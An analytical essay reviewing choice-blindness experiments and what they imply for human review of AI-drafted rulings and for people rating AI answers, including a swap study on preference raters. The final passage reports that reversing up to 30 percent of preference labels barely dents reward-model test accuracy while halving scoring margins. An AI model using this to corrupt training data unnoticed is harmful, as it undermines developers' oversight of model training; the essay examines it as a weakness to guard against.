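In half of the design, people could stop talking when they liked, and their explanations averaged 20 words. In the other half, the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked what else they had thought of, for up to a minute. These explanations averaged 97 words, which gave more opportunity to spot any invented reasons.

The researchers then counted many features of speech that might reveal a confabulated reason: hedges such as "perhaps" and "I suppose", pauses, laughter, nouns, emotional adjectives, and the pronouns that lie-detection software relies on. They also measured how complex the language was. The table gives some of the results as a percentage of the words spoken.

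| Measure | Short, real choice | Short, swapped | Long, real choice | Long, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 6.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Silent pauses | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Nouns | 9.1 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Positive adjectives | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| First-person pronouns | 7.1 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Explanations given with and without a swap did not differ significantly in length, and people said about as much about the face itself in both. Only two differences reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the long explanations, people used fewer nouns and fewer positive adjectives after a swap. Neither difference appeared when the researchers checked the explanations from 2005. They had made more than 50 comparisons, enough for chance to produce two or three "significant" results, and neither difference remains significant after a standard correction for this.

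Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, found a possible link between how much detail people give in their reasons and how often they notice a swap. The Chinese students they tested caught 34 percent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 percent between sad ones. Students who named fewer facial features for sad faces than for neutral ones also tended to catch fewer of the sad swaps. Sparse reasons could therefore be a useful warning sign that someone has missed a swap, but the analysis was exploratory. It also seems to include remarks from people who had just caught a swap and would naturally mention features when explaining how they knew.

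### How much the missing difference proves

Johansson and colleagues' failure to find a difference doesn't rule one out. Given their published standard errors, people could have used up to about a quarter more hedges in long explanations after a swap, and the experiment might well have missed it. Most of the small differences in the table are also in the direction one would expect if people were slightly less at ease explaining a choice that wasn't theirs. A much larger study might confirm some of them.

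We can fairly safely rule out the large difference that the researchers had predicted, because their methods were sensitive enough to detect more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations in the same recordings. An auditor therefore probably couldn't tell from the tone, fluency or detail of a referee's reasons whether the referee was defending her own decision. Johansson and colleagues note that even with deliberate lies, untrained people do about as well as chance and finely tuned software is right only 60 to 65 percent of the time.

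Whether people also invent the reasons for their real choices is a separate question. In a commentary published with the paper, the neuroscientists James Moore and Patrick Haggard take the similarity between the two kinds of explanation to imply that the same process may produce both. That is possible, but similar wording doesn't establish it. One person may remember that she liked a woman's eyes, while another may just look at the photograph in her hand and remark on the eyes. Counting the words they use wouldn't show which of them was remembering her reason.

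The explanations might instead be similar because people kept reporting their original reasons even after a swap. Johansson and colleagues find this unconvincing, because the explanations often fit the swapped face too well. For example, one participant who had chosen a dark-haired woman claimed to love blondes.

### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

Reasons might still be a useful safeguard if writing them out made people examine the decision. That depends on how critically people read reasons they believe are their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015), participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's, though one was actually their own.

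Of the participants who didn't notice that the argument was their own, 56 percent in one experiment and 58 percent in another rejected it. They were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong, so believing the argument was someone else's seems to have improved their judgment as well as making them more critical.

About half of the participants, however, recognized the argument as their own. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the researchers excluded these people from the analysis, and that they tended to have done well on the problems. When they are included, only around 28 percent of participants rejected an argument of their own without recognizing it, and some of those may not have been paying attention.

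Still, the result gives some reason to worry about AI drafts that end up looking like the reviewer's own work. A referee might read a paragraph skeptically when it is labeled as the tool's, but less critically once it is in her ruling among sentences she has edited. The experiment didn't test this, because it presented people's own arguments as someone else's, rather than someone else's arguments as their own.

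*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) is a follow-up that used numbers instead of arguments. Online participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each of their answers beside one from "another participant" and could revise their own. On one or two questions, the researchers switched the labels, so that the participant's real answer was attributed to the other person and a number the participant hadn't given for that country was labeled as their own.

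The researchers measured how far people moved toward the other answer:

weight of advice = |final answer − answer labeled as own| ÷ |answer labeled as other's − answer labeled as own|

A weight of 0 means ignoring the other answer and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. In the first experiment, a woman who answered 75 would have been told that she had said 67 and that someone else had said 75. People who missed the switch gave the supposed advice an average weight of 0.39. At that weight, her final answer would be about 70, which is closer to 67 than to her original 75.

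In three further experiments, people gave their real answer an average weight of 0.22 to 0.29 when it was labeled as the other person's, so they again favored the number with their name on it. When the labels were true, they gave the other person's answer a weight of 0.16 to 0.23. These averages exclude the 16 to 32 percent of participants who said afterwards that they had noticed a change, although few of them could identify where it was.

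Trouche and colleagues conclude that an external cue that an answer is one's own, such as a label, can override internal cues, such as memory. To test whether people stick with the answer labeled as theirs because they think up reasons for it, the researchers told one group to answer as fast as possible. That group was just as attached to the labeled answer. But it was less than a second faster on average (5.4 seconds against 6.3), which is too small a difference to prevent people from thinking of reasons.

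Participants who guessed at life expectancy in a six-minute online task had little memory of their answers to check the label against. A referee who has sat through a hearing has much more to remember, and can check a file with her name on it against that memory.

### Guided questioning before the photograph comes back

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had not tested whether people could do better with coaching. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 30 French management and engineering students and added a long interview (*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, 2013). The design called for three swaps per student. After two of them, the experimenter kept the swapped photograph in view and asked the usual question of why the student had chosen this face.

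After the other swap, the photograph stayed face down while the interviewer helped the student relive the moment of choosing. The student tried to hear the question and see the two faces again, then describe what happened next. The interviewer asked questions such as where the student had looked first and what had happened just before the student pointed, but never asked why and avoided suggesting anything about the faces. The student turned the photograph over only after 17 to 45 minutes.

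| | Guided interview | Usual question |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 25 | 48 |
| Caught at once | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Identified readily when the researchers revealed the trick | 9 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
| Weaker late detections | 3 (12%) | 7 (15%) |
| Total detected | 20 (80%) | 16 (33%) |

Detection rose from a third to four fifths in the guided condition, even though students there had to remember the faces for far longer. This is good evidence that students often still had the information they needed to notice a swap, and that asking them "why?" with the photograph in front of them didn't prompt them to use that information. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that people asked the usual question just comment on the picture they can see, which would also explain why reasons for real and swapped choices sound alike.

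The 80 percent total calls for caution because more than half of those detections came only at the end, and the paper describes guided interviews only for swapped photographs. A student who learned that some of the pictures had been swapped could reasonably suspect the one she had been interviewed about for half an hour. The paper gives "This was when you asked me a lot of questions" as an example of how participants picked out a suspect picture. Without guided interviews about real choices, the study also cannot show how often the method would lead people to disown a photograph they had actually chosen.

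Immediate detections avoid the first of these problems. Their rate also tripled, from 5 of 48 cases to 8 of 25, but these are small numbers. The interviewer had performed the trick and so knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the transcripts show no leading questions about the faces, but the interviewer's manner could still have given a hint. The counts are also slightly unreliable, since the paper elsewhere gives 24 guided and 46 unguided reports rather than 25 and 48.

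It is also unclear why students detected more after the interviews. The interviews had them recall the pictures repeatedly, and Petitmengin and colleagues themselves credit this for the extra detections. They argue that the students' descriptions of how they chose must therefore be reliable. That doesn't follow, because remembering which face you picked is different from knowing what made you pick it. A shopper could remember which stockings she chose without knowing that their position had influenced her.

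Some students described their decision in detail and still missed the swap. Petitmengin and colleagues discuss four guided students who never noticed it, and describe three of their accounts as particularly detailed and consistent. These students had apparently chosen by the overall feeling a face gave them, whereas most of those who noticed the swap had compared features.

### Written reasons as proof of ownership

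If Nevada required its referees to add a paragraph explaining why they agreed with each AI-drafted ruling, a referee who had reached the same conclusion independently could write it easily, but so could one who had read "deny" and then looked through the draft and found reasons to support it. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a reader could tell the two paragraphs apart by their style.

The paragraph would still help a supervisor check whether the ruling is right. If the referee writes that the worker never tried the night shift, the supervisor can check that against the transcript. This works just as well if the referee thought of the reason after ruling, or got it from the tool.

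Details that a transcript wouldn't capture would be better evidence that she contributed something herself. Nevada's tool works from a transcript, so a remark about how long a witness hesitated before answering probably came from someone at the hearing. The remark would show that she had paid attention, but not that the hesitation decided the case or that she would have ruled the same way without the draft.

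The timing of the reasons matters more than their quality. In the swap experiments, people gave their reasons with the wrong choice already in front of them, much as a referee does when she justifies a finished draft. If she instead writes "allow: employer gave no notice of the change" before opening the draft, she has a dated record of her earlier judgment to compare with the ruling. The note may not capture everything that influenced her, and the stocking experiment suggests that it often won't. But if the ruling is later "deny", the note shows that she first decided the opposite, and the reason she gave makes it unlikely that she chose "allow" by mistake.

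An office that can't arrange this could still use the easiest part of Petitmengin and colleagues' method by asking the referee what she decided, and how she decided it, before showing her the ruling. Their study doesn't show whether a minute of this would help as much as half an hour.

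## Replications, and evidence that people notice but say nothing

In Petitmengin and colleagues' study, students often reported a swap only at the end, so it is unclear whether they had noticed it at the time. The same doubt applies to every experiment that counts an unreported swap as unnoticed. Many laboratories have confirmed that people let swaps pass without comment, but whether those people fail to notice them is much less certain.

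### The replication record

In the Lund dissertation, Vogel counts at least 60 studies that replicate choice blindness and lists them in an appendix. Many come from teams without Johansson, Hall or their close colleagues, so low reporting is not specific to one laboratory. The Maastricht group of Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach accounts for about ten, and others come from Ireland, Singapore, France and Argentina.

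Sixty is a generous count, though, because the list includes the original experiment, counts the jam and tea study twice, and contains several manuscripts that were still unpublished. It also seems to include any study in which some people accepted some swaps, however few. In one listed study, which used familiar brands of chocolate, children caught about 85 percent of the swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. The effect has replicated, but not at a consistent rate.

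The results are more convincing if the researchers preregistered their experiments, committing to their predictions and analysis before collecting data. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) may report a preregistered experiment. The journal labels it a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan in advance, but the paper doesn't link to a plan. It is unclear how many other teams, if any, preregistered.

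There appears to be no meta-analysis of the results. There is also no obvious multi-laboratory replication, in which many teams run the same protocol, though that is harder to rule out. So nobody has a reliable average detection rate, or knows how many unpublished experiments found that people caught nearly everything.

### Testing whether silent people noticed

Pablo Grassi and colleagues at the University of Tübingen designed the study in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published in December 2025, to find people who notice a swap and say nothing. In their first experiment, 41 people who had not been told to watch for errors saw 30 pairs of color photographs for three seconds each, and picked the photograph in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. In 16 of the 30 trials, they then looked at a cross for 2.5 seconds and a single picture for five seconds,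 and explained aloud why they had chosen that picture. In eight of those 16 trials, the computer showed the picture they had rejected.

At the end, the researchers asked people whether anything about the experiment had seemed special. They then revealed the swaps, asked people why they hadn't mentioned any they had noticed, and gave them a sheet of all 30 pairs on which to mark the swapped ones. A second experiment used much the same procedure with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, the usual material in this field.

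| | Color photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at once | 185 (56.4%) | 110 (59.8%) |
| Identified afterwards | 277 (84%) | 80 (43%) |
| Reported at once, identified afterwards, or both | 302 (92%) | 132 (72%) |
| Clearly unreported swaps that people identified afterwards | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |
| Reported swaps that people identified again afterwards | 86.5% | 52.7% |
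| Genuine choices wrongly marked as swaps | 3% | 9% |

With color photographs, people could later identify most of the swaps they had not reported at the time, and they seldom marked a genuine choice as a swap. The gap between reporting and later identification was widest for the first swap, which 10 people reported at the time and 31 identified afterwards. Offering about half of the participants a chance to win a 50-euro coupon made no detectable difference to reporting.

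The face experiment gives much weaker evidence of silent noticing, because people identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had let pass. But the memory test worked badly with faces. People failed to mark almost half of the swaps they had pointed out minutes earlier, so the test must also have missed many swaps they had noticed silently.

A rough correction is possible. Let U be the number of unreported swaps, I the number of those that people later identified, r the share of noticed swaps that the test picks up, and f the share of genuine choices that people wrongly mark. If silently noticed swaps are as easy to remember as reported ones, then

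number noticed silently = (I − fU) ÷ (r − f)

With this correction, people noticed about 32 of the 68 unreported face swaps ((20 − 0.087 × 68) ÷ (0.527 − 0.087)) and about 133 of the 138 unreported color photograph swaps. They would then have missed roughly half of the unreported swaps in the face experiment and almost none in the photograph experiment. The correction probably underestimates how many they noticed, since saying "that's not the one I picked" must help people remember the occasion.

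Grassi and colleagues pool the two experiments and estimate that 65.5 percent of unreported swaps were covert detections. Pooling hides the large difference between the materials. Vogel's tables show that 27 of the earlier studies used pictures of faces, so the face experiment is the better guide to what happened in those studies.

Some of the later identifications may also be deductions people made only after learning about the swaps. The answers people gave before the researchers revealed the trick are more convincing. When asked the open question, 30 of the 41 participants in the photograph experiment mentioned the changed pictures (seven gave no recorded answer), as did 11 of the 20 in the face experiment. Most people who chose between photographs knew that something was wrong, but they may not have noticed each swap as it happened.

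### Ten people who never spoke up

The average of 56.4 percent hides an odd pattern. If every swap had an independent 56.4 percent chance of drawing a report, the chance that a given person would stay silent on all eight would be

(1 − 0.564)⁸ = 0.436⁸ ≈ 0.0013

If all 41 participants had the same independent chance of reporting each swap, the expected number reporting none of the eight would be about 0.05, and the expected number reporting all eight would be 0.4. In fact, ten people reported none and eight reported all. Differences in how easy the swaps were to catch don't explain the ten who reported none, because for the same average reporting rate, such differences make that outcome even less likely.

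Part of the clustering could come from people getting used to speaking up. Once someone has said "I chose the other one" and the experimenter hasn't minded, saying it again is easier. But if each silent person had a 24 percent chance of speaking up for the first time at each swap, the same rate as at the first swap, about 11 percent of people, or four or five of the 41, would never have spoken. The actual number was ten, about twice as many.

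The ten later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps, about the same as everyone else, which suggests they weren't simply inattentive. They seem to have recognized mismatches as well as the others could, but responded to them differently. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One reacted to the first two with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for liking the picture. In the 2005 face experiment, any sign of noticing counted as detection, so that person would have been classed as a detector.

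People who reported only some of the swaps had other reasons for not reporting the rest. Most who answered the question thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had malfunctioned.

Whether people stayed silent therefore depended partly on the person, at least with color photographs. This was less true with faces, where only one of the 23 participants stayed silent throughout and three reported everything. If referees vary in the same way, an office whose referees report 56 percent of altered rulings might have some who report every alteration and some who report none. Having a silent referee review her own files again would achieve little.

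Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. If they knew they hadn't chosen it, they were playing along rather than confabulating. Some of the fluent explanations that Johansson and colleagues collected in 2006 may also have come from people who were playing along.

### What pupils and brain scans add

Pupils widen when people are surprised, so Grassi and colleagues measured pupil size during the five seconds before each explanation. They had usable data from 35 people in the photograph experiment and 21 in the face experiment. With color photographs, pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for genuine choices, by 0.65 on a standardized scale when people reported the swap and 0.53 when they identified it only later. For swaps they never identified, the difference was 0.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11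 to 0.61. That estimate is based on very little data, since the time-course analysis had only 16 such swaps, from 11 people.

A simple rule based on pupil size distinguished swapped pictures from genuine ones 65.5 percent of the time, but it could not predict which swaps people would report. This fits the idea that people who didn't report a swap were as surprised as people who did.

The face results are harder to interpret. Grassi and colleagues had predicted that a truly unnoticed swap would not change pupil size. Yet pupils widened about as much for swapped faces people neither reported nor identified (0.53) as for those they reported (0.52). Perhaps people noticed these swaps and then forgot them. Or perhaps pupils respond to a mismatch the person isn't aware of, in which case pupil widening is poor evidence of covert detection. The design also allows a simpler explanation. Swapped pictures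 were always ones the person had rejected, and genuine pictures were always ones they had chosen, so pupils might react differently to the two even without a mismatch.

The two camps describe an earlier eye-tracking study by Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues differently. Vogel writes that pupil size differed very little between missed swaps and genuine choices, and regards this as strong evidence against silent noticing. Grassi and colleagues point out that pupils did widen for missed swaps, though less than for detected ones. The study had no later memory test, so its missed swaps could easily include some that people noticed but didn't report.

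Vogel's own brain-imaging experiment, with 57 people, gives some support to the view that people really do fail to notice swaps. When people detected a swap, areas involved in tracking rewards, predicting sensations and reasoning became more active. No area became more active when they missed one. But when people explained a choice after a missed swap, areas that Vogel associates with checking memories and with effortful reasoning were more active. Vogel suggests that the brain was reconciling a true memory with a false belief. People who knew that the face was wrong and had to invent a reason for choosing it might well show the same activity.

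### When the experimenter looks incompetent

If silence depends partly on trust in the procedure, people should speak up more when the procedure looks shoddy. Marchant and colleagues tested this in three experiments, each using 15 pairs of faces with swaps on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. Participants explained each choice by clicking a button instead of talking. The options included "Eyes", "Mouth" and, in the first two experiments, "I chose the other card".

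The first experiment had 77 students in three groups. For two of the groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the task after the eighth pair, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He acted confident with one group and admitted to the other that he didn't really have the skills. The third group was a control and had no error.

| Group | First swap (before the error) | Second swap | Third swap |
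|---|---|---|---|
| Competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| No error | 13% | 13% | 29% |
| Incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |

Reporting quadrupled immediately after the incompetent repair. By the third swap, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and either praised or criticized the laboratory. Of the 20 students who heard the criticism, 25 percent reported the first swap, compared with none of the 21 who heard the praise. The gap had disappeared by the third swap. In the third experiment, 442 people took part online, and a welcome message made the researchers seem either more or less experienced. The effect on the first swap was small and would not be significant in a standard two-sided test.

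The second experiment suggests that the criticism made people readier to report swaps rather than better at detecting them. Across all three swaps, the critical group reported 20 percent and the other group about 8 percent, but the critical group also wrongly rejected 2.9 percent of genuine choices, against 0.4 percent. By the formulas given earlier, the two groups had similar sensitivity (d′ of about 1.1 for the critical group and 1.2 for the other), but the critical group had a lower threshold (c of about 1.4, against 2.0). These figures are only suggestive because they rest on about eight false alarms.

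In the first experiment, by contrast, false alarms didn't rise along with reporting, which suggests that those students may have started to look harder. Either way, a remark in a waiting room can't have changed how well anyone could see. Some of the variation in detection rates between published studies may come from how professional the researchers seemed.

Marchant and colleagues' results also make it harder to attribute the silence to embarrassment. Clicking a button is easier than contradicting a person, yet only about 13 percent of the students clicked it at the first swap. Perhaps most hadn't noticed. They saw each pair for only two seconds, compared with five in the Tübingen face experiment.

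### Forgetting is not enough

People may miss a changed answer because they have forgotten the original. The Maastricht group tested this explanation in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. They asked 88 people, mostly psychology students, to rate how sympathetic they found 20 women's faces, from 1 to 10. Two seconds after each rating, the face reappeared with the rating below it, and participants typed a reason for ten of the ratings. The researchers had changed three of those ten by three points.

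Participants objected to 107 of the 264 altered ratings, or 40.5 percent. (The abstract mistakenly gives about 41 percent as the share they missed.) They then filled in questionnaires, learned that the computer had altered some of their ratings, and tried to recall the originals.

Participants recalled the exact original for 46.2 percent of the altered ratings and 45.8 percent of the unaltered ones. Among the altered ratings, they recalled 42.7 percent of the originals when they had missed the alteration and 52.3 percent when they had caught it. This difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect of memory. Participants gave the false rating as their own 2.7 percent of the time. If answers within one point count as matches, they gave the original in 84.5 percent of cases and the false rating in 9.5 percent.

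So people often let a false rating stand when they could still produce the true one a few minutes later. The alterations did affect recall, though. Recalled ratings differed from the originals by about half a point, twice as much as for unaltered ratings, and tended to shift toward the false value. A matching answer also doesn't prove that someone remembered her rating. She might have looked at the face again and rated it afresh, and her answer would often match the original because her taste hadn't changed.

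Other results also indicate that forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Vogel cites a study in which people correctly recognized 84 percent of their choices after a swap experiment, and another that found no link between misses and working memory. In the pension experiment, McLaughlin and Somerville analyzed what people said after missing a swap and found that 62 percent of the responses still followed their initial preferences.

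None of this shows that people had noticed the change. The Maastricht experiment makes forgetting a less likely explanation, but it can't establish whether people failed to compare the rating with their memory, blamed themselves or kept quiet.

### The case for real blindness

The Lund researchers have long known about the objection that people might notice a swap and keep quiet. Their best answer is an experiment that removed the reason for silence by telling some participants to look for swaps. Vogel and colleagues presented it in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (2022), and Vogel's dissertation gives the numbers. Two hundred people chose between faces online, with eight swaps each, and could reject a face by clicking "I actually preferred the other face". The half who knew nothing of the swaps missed 58 percent of them, while the half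 who were told to expect swaps and catch them still missed 24 percent.

People trying to report every swap have no reason to hide one, so most of that 24 percent must be swaps they didn't notice or didn't feel sure enough about to click. If the instructions don't make people worse at noticing, at least 24 percent of swaps also go unnoticed without them. Noticing a swap but not reporting it can then account for at most 34 of the 58 percentage points, or about three fifths of the misses. The true share is probably lower, because the instructions also made people look harder. The corrected estimate from the Tübingen face experiment, in which people silently noticed about half of the unreported swaps, is within this limit.

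Olson, Artenie and colleagues also conclude in *Exploring the mechanism of choice blindness* that the method works without deceiving anyone, although they think it is unclear how well its effects generalize.

The remaining evidence from the Lund side is weaker. Vogel points to several studies in which people who scored high on compliance or on wanting to look good were no more likely to miss swaps. Grassi and colleagues call these results mixed. Questionnaires about wanting to please would in any case not capture the most common explanation among the ten silent participants in Tübingen, which was that they assumed the swaps were part of the task.

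Remington, White and colleagues (2024), in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*, tested whether people accept swaps to avoid awkwardness with the experimenter. If so, they reasoned, autistic adults, whom they describe as less susceptible to such social demands, should accept fewer. Sixteen autistic and 21 non-autistic adults chose between faces on a computer, with swaps on a fifth of the trials, and the two groups missed the swaps at equivalent rates. Remington and colleagues, who include Hall and Johansson, conclude that social demands don't influence choice blindness. That conclusion is too strong, because a study of 37 people could easily miss a real difference between the groups. The study also tests only social pressure, and an autistic participant could notice a swap but say nothing for other reasons, such as blaming a wrong key press or thinking the swap was part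 of the experiment.

Studies of inattentional blindness, in which people overlook something obvious while attending to something else, have a similar problem. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that people who denied noticing anything unusual could still answer questions about the unexpected object's color or location better than chance. They were biased toward saying they had noticed nothing. Doing better than chance doesn't prove that they consciously saw the object, but it does make "I didn't notice anything" a poor measure of what people took in.

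### Trusting the record over oneself

Both Vogel and Marchant and colleagues favor an explanation that falls somewhere between silence and blindness. It treats the person as weighing two possibilities: that the record is wrong, or that her own sense of a mismatch is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

odds of a swap given the mismatch = prior odds of a swap × (chance of feeling a mismatch if there was a swap ÷ chance of feeling one if there wasn't)

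As a hypothetical example, suppose a referee is 20 times as likely to feel that something is off when software has altered her ruling as when it hasn't. If she believes software alters one ruling in a thousand, the feeling raises the probability of an alteration to only about 2 percent, and she would be sensible to assume she misremembers. If she believes it alters one in five, the same feeling raises the probability to 83 percent.

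Whether she then speaks up depends on what would happen to her if she were wrong. Marchant and colleagues think their actor mainly changed people's estimate of how often errors occur, but they can't rule out that he also made complaining feel less risky.

Two other findings fit this account. In the Lund online experiment, people who hadn't been told about the swaps were less likely to catch the first one if it came later, perhaps because each genuine choice had strengthened their trust. In Tübingen, people became more likely to report swaps as they saw more of them. If referees behave similarly, they are least likely to report an alteration when it is the first after years of accurate records.

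Vogel also describes an experiment in which eighty participants dragged a cursor to the face they preferred. On some trials, the computer forced the cursor to the other face but then showed participants the one they had wanted. They rejected it 59 percent of the time, with high confidence, apparently because they relied on where the cursor had gone rather than on which face they liked. A referee might likewise disown a correct ruling because she remembers clicking the wrong box.

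The two camps are closer than you would guess from their papers' titles. Grassi and colleagues also accept that a convincing trick can persuade people that they must have misremembered, but they call this a reasonable response to strong evidence rather than blindness. The camps still disagree about how often people sense no mismatch at all. This appears to be rare with memorable photographs, but it may happen in a fifth to a quarter of swaps with briefly shown faces of strangers, based on the Tübingen estimate and the Lund result with instructions. There is no comparable estimate for rulings or other professional decisions.

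### Why silence and blindness need different remedies

Showing the original entry beside the final ruling would help a referee who missed the change or blamed herself for the mismatch. It would do little for a referee who noticed the change but assumed that a supervisor or the legal department had authorized it. That referee needs to know that nobody else is supposed to change her rulings, and needs an easy way to object.

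Encouraging people to speak up can only bring out what they have already noticed. If it only makes people more willing to complain, they will also complain more often about records that nobody altered. The criticism in Marchant and colleagues' waiting room seems to have had this effect.

An agency can't tell from its complaint figures whether referees miss the changes or notice them and say nothing. It could find out by altering some test files and later asking the referees which ones had changed, as the Tübingen researchers did with their sheet of photographs. Referees who pick out many of the files they had signed without comment probably need a better way to object, while those who can't may need a better display. The second conclusion is less certain because the Tübingen participants failed to recognize almost half of the swapped faces they had already reported aloud.

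## A swap experiment with people rating AI answers

Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026) reports a swap experiment that used AI output, unlike those described so far. The participants did a routine but influential kind of review, comparing two AI answers to the same prompt. AI companies pay workers to make these comparisons, and each one becomes a training pair with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", as Lambert explains in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. The company uses these pairs to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then trains its chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

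Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each person read 20 pairs of short answers from a public dataset and clicked the one they thought was better in each pair. After ten of these choices, a new page showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and the person had to write a reason in English that met a minimum length. On four of those ten pages, the answer was the one the person had rejected. Each new page appeared less than a second after the click, but the person could no longer see the other answer.

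They caught 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. In a questionnaire at the end, 20 workers (40 percent) showed some awareness that something had been wrong. Only 11 had objected to a swap at the time, so at least nine showed awareness only after letting every swap pass. Some of them may have noticed at once and kept quiet, as the memory tests and pupil measurements in Tübingen suggest people do.

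### What the workers wrote

Wu also had the written reasons sorted by which answer they described.

| What the reason referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The answer the worker had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Neither answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

One worker praised an answer because "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do", but those details were in the answer the worker had chosen, not the one on the screen. Another praised a clear list of steps that appeared only in the swapped answer.

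When coding detection, Wu labels every missed swap "confabulated", which is too strong. The worker who wrote about Columbus may have been giving the true reason for the choice, perhaps from memory without rereading the page. The 42 reasons that fit only the swapped answer are much more likely to be confabulated. The 71 vague ones ("Good response. I like it") could be either true reasons or confabulations.

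Johansson and colleagues found that the style of an explanation reveals almost nothing about whether the answer was swapped, but in 69 of the 182 missed swaps (38 percent) the content didn't match the answer it was attached to. An auditor could look for such mismatches and check the file when, for example, a referee's stated reason supports "allow" but the recorded decision is "deny". How well this works would depend on how often people's reasons fail to match records that nobody has altered.

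### How firm is the 9 percent?

The figure is low partly because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker explicitly said that the displayed answer was not the one they had chosen. A worker who criticized the answer they had supposedly just picked as better still counted as having missed the swap. The 2005 face experiment used a looser rule, so the difference between its 13 percent and Wu's 9 percent doesn't show that people are worse at noticing swapped text than swapped faces.

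Two language models decided which reasons met the rule, and they agreed on every one. Agreement between models can be misleading. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models scoring legal analyses for comprehensiveness agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average. Still, Wu's count is probably about right by its own rule, because it takes little judgment to recognize "This is not the answer I selected" as an objection. The sorting in the table is less reliable, since language models did most of that too and a second round of review reclassified 13 cases.

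Wu's published 95 percent interval puts detection between about 6 and 14 percent. That treats the 200 swaps as independent, although they came from only 50 people. If every swap had an independent 9 percent chance of detection, the share of people catching at least one of four would be

1 − 0.91⁴ ≈ 0.31

The actual share was 22 percent, or 11 people, when chance would predict about 16. Detections were also concentrated in fewer people than expected with the color photographs in Tübingen. With 18 detections spread over 11 people, the sampling variance is roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times what the published interval assumes, depending on how many each person caught. A corrected interval would run from about 5 percent to 15 or 17 percent, which is wider but still low.

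A more serious problem is that the workers may not have had real preferences to begin with. They had to pick a winner in every pair, and Wu removed only pairs whose wording was nearly identical. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that ratings of AI answers often record a weak preference or none at all, especially on questions of value, though they accept that people have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Wu reports that the original raters in the dataset used for the swap experiment had agreed with the researchers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

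A worker who picked an answer more or less at random never formed a judgment, which is the first of the five steps. Her silence is therefore weak evidence of whether she would notice a change to a decision she cared about. Showing workers the same pairs again later would help to distinguish those who had no real preference from those who had one but missed the swap, and Wu lists this as future work. A referee who has sat through a hearing will usually have a firmer view than someone skimming two short paragraphs for pay.

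The workers also had reasons not to report a swap. Wu admitted only people with approval rates of at least 95 percent on Prolific, and someone who depends on that rating may not want to tell a researcher that the software is broken. Marchant and colleagues also found that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable, and nothing else about the page suggested a fault.

Some of the "workers" may also have been chatbots, but this is a smaller worry. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably written by AI, but around 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Wu disabled copying and pasting and screened for automated traffic, which should have kept most bots out.

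### A missed swap is not a wrong label

Wu presents the result as a threat to training data, but the software recorded each choice before it displayed the wrong answer. Even a worker who missed all four swaps left 20 labels as she had entered them. So the human experiment corrupted no labels and can't show how often workers' labels are wrong. It does show that if something else had altered a worker's record and she had then seen the altered version, she would probably have accepted it.

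Recorded ratings do get altered outside experiments. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of rated AI answers. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, and people found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Raters in ordinary work have even less chance to catch such an error than those in Wu's experiment, because they usually aren't asked to explain their choices or shown the stored result.

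Another of Wu's experiments gives a much stronger reason to worry about altered records than the swaps do. Wu reversed a share of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Reversing about 16 percent of the labels halved the margin by which a smaller model scored preferred answers above rejected ones. For a larger model, it took about 33 percent. But with 30 percent reversed, accuracy on the standard test fell by only 4.5 percentage points. A developer who relied on that test could miss a lot of damage, and asking the original raters to check their records would be a poor backup.

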